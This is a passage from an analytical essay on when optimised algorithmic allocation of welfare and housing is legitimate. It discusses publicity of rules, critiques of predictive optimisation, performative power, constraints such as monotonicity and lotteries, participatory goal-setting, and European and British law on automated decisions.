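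Even a harmless message changes the data, much as the flood payments in Bangladesh did. If the office retrains its algorithm without recording who saw a message, the algorithm may stop selecting people to receive the warning that made them report.

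## What legitimacy requires of an optimised allocation

Australia's averaging method calculated some debts incorrectly. Even when it got the amount right, it did not prove that the person owed the money, so the government had no authority to send any bill on that evidence alone. This lack of authority is a problem of legitimacy, meaning a decision system's standing to bind the people it governs.

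Suppose a city buys a secret formula from a company and uses it to decide who gets a home. The formula ranks need perfectly, so it makes no mistakes about any racial group. But the city council never voted on what should count as need, refused applicants cannot find out why they were refused, and no official can overrule the result. The formula's accuracy does not remove these faults. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness and machine learning, puts legitimacy ahead of fairness between groups, because legitimacy concerns whether anyone should use the system at all. The chapter adds that many firms have found it fairly easy to equalise results between groups without answering that question.

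Public acceptance is a poor test of legitimacy too. In *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020), Ruotong Wang, Max Harper and Haiyi Zhu ran an online experiment in which people rated an algorithm as fairer when it decided in their favour. The decision affected their ratings more than being told that the algorithm was very biased against some groups. A programme that helps most of its applicants could therefore be popular even if it has no justification to offer those it refuses.

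The questions themselves can do harm. Batya Kemper, a law student who had helped social workers in California use the VI-SPDAT, argues in CHRGJ's *Sorting in Place of Solutions for Homeless Populations* that the survey would stigmatise people even if it were reliable and unbiased. Low scorers could be refused help, and high scorers risked being institutionalised against their will. Kemper also heard several accounts of police or prosecutors improperly accessing the database of answers. This is one person's experience and partly second-hand, but it suggests another reason why clients in Los Angeles hid facts from interviewers, one that a more accurate score would not remove.

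### Rules that people may not know

A public authority that decides who gets a home owes the people it refuses an explanation, and it cannot justify a rule to them while keeping the rule secret. Philosophers call this the publicity requirement. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) cites Seth Lazar's version, which requires people who use machine learning to govern others to be able to explain what they are doing.

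Secrecy also stops people from planning. Wang and colleagues imagine a state that replaces its minimum driving age with a secret risk score. Families can no longer tell when a teenager will be able to drive, so they cannot plan to buy a car or move further from school. Similarly, a homeless applicant who does not know whether they will get a home in three months or never cannot sensibly decide whether to take a bad room across town.

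The main reply is that disclosure can hurt the neediest. In the earlier example of five applicants and three homes, the applicant with the second-greatest need missed out on a home because two less needy people had learned how to score well. That applicant would have had good reason to vote for secrecy.

That reply is an argument against publishing every weight, but not against publicity itself. A city can announce that it keeps the weights secret to stop better-advised applicants from jumping the queue, and that reason still holds once people know it. The publicity requirement rules out reasons that would stop holding if the city told them to the people affected.

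Some of the reasons officials give would fail. *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* reports interviews with 13 policymakers in Los Angeles, several of whom had doubts about telling clients their place in the queue. One said that people would be less likely to engage with the government if they knew a home would take ten years. Another worried that clients near the front would stop seeing their mental health workers. Neither reason concerns false answers. The city would be relying on people's mistaken beliefs to keep them in the system, and could not tell them so without defeating the purpose. A third policymaker worried that the estimates might prove wrong and break clients' trust, which is a better reason because the city could tell clients about it.

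An agency can also disclose which kinds of facts count while keeping their weights secret. If staff in Los Angeles had done this, fewer clients might have hidden facts that would have helped them. Publishing the weights as well increases error, by about 9 percent in the Kenyan experiment when the rule anticipated people's response.

### The case against predictive optimisation

Wang and colleagues go further and argue that predictive optimisation systems should count as illegitimate until someone shows otherwise. By their definition, these systems use machine learning to predict a future outcome and make decisions about individuals based on the prediction. Allegheny County's housing score and Wisconsin's dropout score both fit this definition.

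They make seven objections:

- A good prediction may not show whom help would benefit.
- The outcome in the data may differ from what the agency cares about, as arrests differ from crimes.
- The training data may not match the people the system will judge.
- Nobody can predict individual lives very accurately.
- Error rates differ between groups in ways that no technical fix removes.
- Proper appeals use up the savings from automation.
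- People change their behaviour to suit the score.

To test these objections, Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 reports and articles, found 47 possible examples, and picked eight important ones, including tools for pre-trial detention, child welfare and hiring. They found some evidence for every objection in every case. In 34 of the 56 combinations of objection and case, though, the evidence is partial, meaning it comes from a closely related system or from their own analysis. They attribute this largely to developers' secrecy. The method also shows only that a problem exists, not how large it is.

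These faults can make a system illegitimate because developers win public consent by promising accuracy, fairness and efficiency. If the system does not deliver them, the people using it have misled the public and exceeded the power the public gave them. This is a good argument against overselling, but it does not apply to anyone who promises only what the system can deliver. A county that says its score is only somewhat better than chance and publishes the error rates has told the truth, but it may still owe its applicants reasons and a hearing.

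In a 2023 draft, Wang and colleagues called these systems "presumptively illegitimate". In the abstract of the 2024 published version, they instead wrote that the concerns cause predictive optimisation "to fail on its own terms", which is easier to defend. The project's website keeps the stronger wording. Under either wording, the developer has to justify the system before using it, whereas at present critics usually have to prove harm afterwards. This seems right for public benefits, because the agency has the data and a rejected applicant knows only their own case.

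The definition leaves out much of what has gone wrong in welfare. Australia's averaging used no machine learning, and a proxy means test estimates present poverty instead of predicting a future event. Wang and colleagues say that systems outside the definition are not all legitimate, but someone who used the definition to decide which benefit systems to worry about would miss some of the worst.

Any objection to prediction must also consider what would replace it. Wang and colleagues discuss a defence of algorithms by Johnson and Zhang, who point out that ordinary eligibility categories are crude, that governments rarely test whether they work, and that organised groups lobby to be included. Wang and colleagues reply that governments could test categories, and that simple formulas can be about as accurate as machine learning. They cite eligibility for COVID-19 vaccines as an example of categories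 working well. The food-aid experiment in Lebanon is less encouraging for categories, because the score based on experts' categories had no clear advantage over the proxy tests.

The standard should rise with the stakes. Wang and colleagues list four factors that raise them: a public decision-maker, little choice for the person, severe consequences, and a decision that imposes a burden instead of offering an opportunity. All four apply to a model that picks benefit claims for fraud checks. An offer of housing looks like an opportunity, but rationing makes the distinction less clear. A family that loses a food parcel it has received for three years will experience the decision as a burden, even if the agency describes it as giving the parcel to someone else.

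### Reasons and appeals

Officials act arbitrarily when they apply a rule inconsistently, or when they consistently apply a rule that has no good reason behind it, like a coach who picks runners by the colour of their shoes. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* takes this distinction from Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman. Software mostly removes inconsistency, but it can make a bad rule worse by applying it to everyone. Unlike a rejected borrower, who can try another bank, someone denied a state benefit cannot try another state.

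Defenders of algorithms reply that people are opaque too. A caseworker who turns someone down may not know their own real motive and may make up a reason afterwards. Two caseworkers may decide the same case differently. An analyst can test a model, but not a caseworker, on thousands of invented applicants to see what changes the outcome.

The textbook chapter cites the legal scholar Katherine Strandburg's point that offices require written reasons because people are inscrutable and prone to error. A written reason lets a supervisor or judge check whether the facts support the decision, whatever the official was thinking. So the opacity of human minds does not justify using a machine that gives no reasons.

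However, the offices a model would replace may not meet this standard. One of the Los Angeles policymakers said that if a politician called about a client, staff had to do what the politician wanted, whatever the client's score. Applicants lower on the list could not have appealed against a call they did not know about. A system that logged every exception would make such favours easier to find. A useful comparison covers how each procedure would run in practice, including who could see the exceptions.

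Decisions are also harder to appeal when a model learns its rules from data. If a legislature wrote the rule, an applicant can argue that the software did not follow the law or that the decision does not serve the law's purpose. The only reason for a learned weight may be that it improved the predictions, so an applicant can check the facts the model used but can challenge little else.

Correct facts may not be enough to make an allocation legitimate. The textbook chapter describes an automated assessment for home care that had a field for foot problems. An assessor recorded that one person had none, because the person was an amputee. An explanation of the decision would have repeated this entry, which correctly answered the form's question. Someone must have the power to consider facts that the form has no place for.

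Hearing appeals takes staff time, and Wang and colleagues argue that this undercuts the efficiency that makes automation attractive. Whether it does depends on how many people appeal and how long each appeal takes. Suppose automation saves an hour on each of 1,000 applications, 600 applicants are refused, and 52 percent of those appeal, as in Lebanon. If each of the 312 appeals takes an hour, the agency still saves 688 hours. If each takes three hours, it saves only 64. None of the eight systems that Wang and colleagues studied seemed to offer a satisfactory way to contest a decision, so their advertised savings probably leave out most of the time that appeals would take.

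### Steering people who have no alternative

A planner that anticipates people's responses can also use its rule to change what they do. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) gives a way to measure how much it could change their behaviour. The paper is about digital platforms, but its definition also works for a benefit office.

A planner's performative power is the largest average change it could cause in people's data through its choice of rule, whether or not it adopts that rule. To calculate it, an analyst chooses a population, the data of interest and a measure of how much those data change. For each rule the planner could adopt, the analyst then works out how far each person's data would move and takes the average.

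Because the definition uses the largest average effect, the measured effect of any one action sets a minimum for the planner's power. In Indonesia, the census question about televisions cut reported ownership by 1.7 percentage points. If a changed answer counts as 1 and an unchanged answer as 0, the government's power over that answer was at least 0.017. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that an analyst can use the measure in advance, to ask what a planner could bring about, or afterwards, to assess what it did.

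Performative power also limits what a planner can gain by steering, so a planner with little power has little reason to steer. If a planner has power P, and moving a person's data by one unit changes its loss by at most K, then the performatively optimal model has an average loss at most 4KP lower than a model fitted to existing data. The population that results from deploying any model lies within P of the present one, so any two such populations lie within 2P of each other. Swapping one for the other changes a model's average loss by at most 2KP, and the 4KP bound comes from making this swap once for each of the two models.

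In Hardt and colleagues' model, people will put up with trouble up to the difference in value between what the planner offers and their next best option. Suppose a home is worth 100 to two people. One would otherwise sleep on the street, which is worth 10, and the other could stay with relatives, which is worth 70. The first will put up with 90 units of trouble to qualify and the second with 30. In this model, competition between just two identical firms can reduce their power to zero. A firm has the most power when it can set different terms for each person, because it can then push everyone to their own limit. A housing authority has no competitor, and its power is greatest over the people with the worst alternatives.

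Steering is objectionable in welfare because a homeless applicant, unlike a shopper who can leave a store whose terms they dislike, will comply with almost anything. The best reply is that a ban on steering would be impossible to obey, because every rule steers someone. Uruguay's income limit led people to leave formal jobs although nobody designed it to, and a planner that ignored this response would have pushed them just as hard.

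A more workable demand is that the planner can tell people what it is steering them towards and why. A cash benefit that requires school attendance can meet this demand, since the government announces the condition and parents can argue about it, but a planner that withholds help because hardship is easier to forecast cannot. The paper *prediction performativity and potential outcomes* warns that pursuing accuracy while accounting for how people respond to predictions often has undesirable results, and it mentions predictions of prolonged unemployment that help to cause it.

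Khosrowi, whose work Fybish and Susnjak summarise, criticises both simple attitudes to performativity. Welcoming it may let values shape a forecast until nobody trusts the forecast, while cancelling it out may give up real benefits. An agency can avoid some of these problems by keeping the forecast separate from the choice. Its analysts would honestly estimate what will happen to a family with and without help, and its governing body would decide in public which outcome to aim for. The agency could also reduce its power by improving people's alternatives, such as by providing decent shelters that do not require a score.

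### Legitimacy as limits on the planner

Requirements meant to make an allocation legitimate can keep people homeless. The Los Angeles policymakers saw a simulation in which AI matching moved about 300 more people out of homelessness than the historical policy did. If a demand for simpler or more open rules blocked a gain of that size, about 300 people would stay homeless, and they would have a complaint even though nobody could identify them. The simulation assumes that staff follow every recommendation, so the real gain might be smaller, but those who missed out would have the same complaint.

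A planner can address this complaint by treating each requirement as a limit on which rules it can choose, and calculating how much expected benefit is lost by imposing it. The planner looks for the rule with the greatest expected benefit within its budget, and each requirement removes some rules from consideration. By the planner's own estimates, removing rules can never improve the best one available. In practice, a limit may improve results by removing a rule that looked good only because of bad data.

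**Barred features.** A planner that is barred from using certain facts, such as race or nationality, loses whatever information they carried. The Kenyan simulations dropped features because they were easy to manipulate, so they do not measure how much worse a planner performs when a feature is barred on moral grounds. There also seems to be no published comparison of Allegheny County's score with one that uses race. Barring a feature does not guarantee equal treatment either, as Amsterdam found with its first model. The city could discover the bias against people without Dutch nationality only because it had nationality data for testing, so an agency should keep barred facts out of the rule but let its auditors use them.

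A planner might be limited to rules simple enough to state, such as a few features with whole-number weights. In some fields, researchers have found that this loses little accuracy. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which a linear model with two features predicted reoffending nearly as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool with access to 137. The credit-scoring company FICO also chose simpler models after finding that complex ones did only slightly better. Housing records may contain more complicated patterns, so an agency should fit both kinds of model to its own data before assuming that the simple one is good enough. A simple public rule is also easier to game, which a comparison on old records would not show.

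**A reserve for appeals.** A right to appeal does little good if no places remain. Suppose a city holds back 5 of its 100 homes for three months. This takes a total of 15 months of housing from people near the cut-off. If two appeals succeed, two people whom the score had misjudged get homes, and the other three homes go to the next applicants. The reserve is worthwhile if those two would otherwise have waited many months, but not if reviewers uphold appeals mainly from people who argue well. There seem to be no published measurements of how much housing time such reserves use up or what they achieve.

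**Monotonicity** requires that becoming needier never lower a person's priority. A model can easily break this rule. Wang and colleagues describe one that learned that hospital patients with asthma were less likely to be readmitted, because hospitals had been sending them to intensive care and the better care had lowered their risk.

The same thing could happen in housing. Suppose that 60 percent of disabled applicants and 40 percent of the others will stay homeless without help. The city has been housing half of the disabled applicants, which cuts their risk to 10 percent, and none of the others. The records then show that 35 percent of disabled applicants and 40 percent of the others stayed homeless, so a model fitted to those records gives disabled people lower priority.

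A monotonicity limit forbids this. If the two groups are the same size, the best permitted model predicts 37.5 percent for both, which adds only 0.0006 to the squared error on the records. Even that increase isn't a real loss of accuracy, because the records are misleading. But the limit only ties the two groups. To put disabled applicants first, the planner has to estimate what would happen to each group if they weren't given a home.

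A monotonic rule that rewards worse conditions may encourage them. LYFT, a proposed American score for allocating kidneys, was based on how long each patient would live after a transplant. People whose kidneys failed at a younger age would have been more likely to get one, so patients would have had less reason to look after their kidneys. This was one reason the proposal failed. A planner can give weight to conditions that nobody would bring on deliberately, such as cancer, and no weight to those that people might, such as a thatched roof. A weight of zero satisfies monotonicity and removes the incentive, but the planner loses the information. Published research does not seem to report how much a working benefit programme loses by requiring monotonicity.

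**Lotteries among near-equals.** Wang and colleagues suggest drawing lots among everyone who meets a minimum standard. A narrower version applies only to people whose scores are too close to tell apart. In the example with needs of 10, 9, 8, 7 and 6, drawing lots for the last home between the applicants with needs of 8 and 7 would lower the expected need served from 27 to 26.5. If the score identifies the needier of the two only 60 percent of the time, the expected loss falls to 0.1. The loss is therefore smallest when the score is least reliable. These numbers are invented, and measurements from real programmes are hard to find.

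Most people would object to an employer who hired by tossing a coin, and the textbook chapter says such decisions fail to respect the people concerned. A lottery used only when the reasons run out is different, since it treats equal claims equally and makes clear that the score cannot separate them. A lottery designed to discourage gaming, like the one in the coupon example, is harder to defend because the planner refuses some people with good claims in order to influence others. The planner could justify this to the losers if the deterrent gave honest applicants a better chance overall, but a higher average benefit for the planner would not be enough.

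### Who sets the goal

All these limits assume that somebody has decided what the planner should maximise. The Los Angeles policymakers could not agree on this. They compared a policy that gave every racial group the same rate of permanent supportive housing with one that gave them the same rate of leaving homelessness. One policymaker preferred equal access to housing because past discrimination could skew the predictions of who would leave homelessness. Another pointed out that not everyone needs that kind of housing.

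The disagreement would remain even with perfect data. Suppose two groups of 100 homeless people each must share 60 homes. In both groups, 90 percent of people who get a home leave homelessness. Among those who do not get one, 30 percent of group A and 10 percent of group B leave homelessness, perhaps because landlords discriminate against group B.

| Goal | Homes for A and B | People who leave homelessness, A and B | Total |
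|---|---|---|---|
| Equal access to homes | 30 and 30 | 48 and 34 | 82 |
| Equal outcomes | 20 and 40 | 42 and 42 | 84 |
| Most people out of homelessness | 0 and 60 | 30 and 58 | 88 |

Compared with the allocation that produces the most exits from homelessness, equalising outcomes leads to four fewer exits and equalising access leads to six fewer. The optimiser can calculate these losses but cannot determine which goal justifies them.

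*WeBuildAI*, a 2019 study by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues, let the people involved in a service answer that kind of question. The researchers worked with a Pittsburgh non-profit whose volunteers drive donated food to local charities. Donors, volunteers, charities and the non-profit's staff each helped build a model of how they thought donations should be shared out, either by choosing between pairs of possible recipients or by writing a scoring rule.

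For each donation, every participant's model ranks the charities. The system gives points for each position and adds them up, a method called the Borda count. With more than three charities, one that every model ranks second will beat one that half the models rank first and the other half last. Using this method is therefore a choice about fairness, because it favours compromise.

Participants generally felt that the models represented their views. In a comparison using past donations, the combined system sent food to poorer areas than staff had, without making drives longer. Taking part also exposed inconsistencies in how the organisation made decisions. In this case, letting participants set the goal caused no measured loss of efficiency, though it took everyone's time. But a charity that misses one delivery can get the next, and few of the participants stood to lose anything as important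 as a home. Housing applicants would have a much stronger reason to design a model that favoured people like themselves.

The evidence from Los Angeles is about 13 policymakers' attitudes to using AI to match people with homes. Before the interviews, ten had mixed feelings, two were positive and one was negative. Afterwards, four or five were more positive (the paper's text and table give different numbers) and none was less positive. The one who was negative stayed that way, saying that a computer would sever a human connection. Most of the others wanted people to keep making the final decisions.

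These results show that some officials are willing to try such a system, but are weak evidence of wider acceptance. An AI researcher conducted the interviews and presented the possible gains, and two of the researchers had helped develop the system. Only two of the 13 participants had ever been homeless. The policymakers also distrusted the data, which they called "horrible" and "messy", and three thought that clients or case managers inflated survey answers.

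Explaining a decision may not make people see it as fair. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018), by Reuben Binns and colleagues, tested several styles of explanation in three experiments. The style made a difference mainly when participants could compare more than one, but an applicant normally sees only one. Giving reasons is still useful because an applicant can use them to find a mistake, whether or not they make the decision feel fair.

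### What European law requires

The European Union regulates automated decisions mainly through Article 22 of its General Data Protection Regulation. As adopted in 2016, the article gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects, such as the loss of a benefit. But EU or national law can authorise these decisions if it includes suitable safeguards, so a parliament can still allow fully automated decisions about who gets a benefit. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the article, and its draft kept that exception.

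Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which appears to exempt any score that a caseworker has to approve. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this exemption in 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The same reasoning could apply to a housing score that staff almost always follow.

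Britain loosened its version of the rule with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which permits most automated decisions if the person affected can learn of the decision, comment on it, contest it and have a human intervene. The Act keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records, as many disability and housing decisions do.

The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, classes an AI system as high-risk if public authorities use it to assess eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them (Annex III). Public bodies must assess such a system's effect on fundamental rights before using it, and a person must be able to oversee it. The act also gives people seriously affected by a decision the right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It does not require monotonicity, lotteries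 or a reserve for appeals.

These high-risk rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July, amended the act, partly because the technical standards that developers need were late. Only one of them had appeared by October. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated this October, the rules for systems listed in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products, such as machinery, apply from 2 August 2028. Public authorities may have longer for older systems, since the 2024 text gave them until August 2030 to make those systems comply.

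The amending regulation helps benefit offices check their AI systems for bias. The original act let the developers of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data for this purpose, under strict safeguards. The new text extends this to the organisations that use the systems, and to other AI systems. The regulation gives the example of scoring tools for public permits and licences, which can shut some groups out of public services. A city that bought a scoring model could therefore check for itself whether the model wrongly flagged one ethnic group more often, as long as the check was strictly necessary.

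An averaging formula like Australia's would probably fall outside the AI Act. According to the act's introductory text, its definition of AI should not cover systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people.
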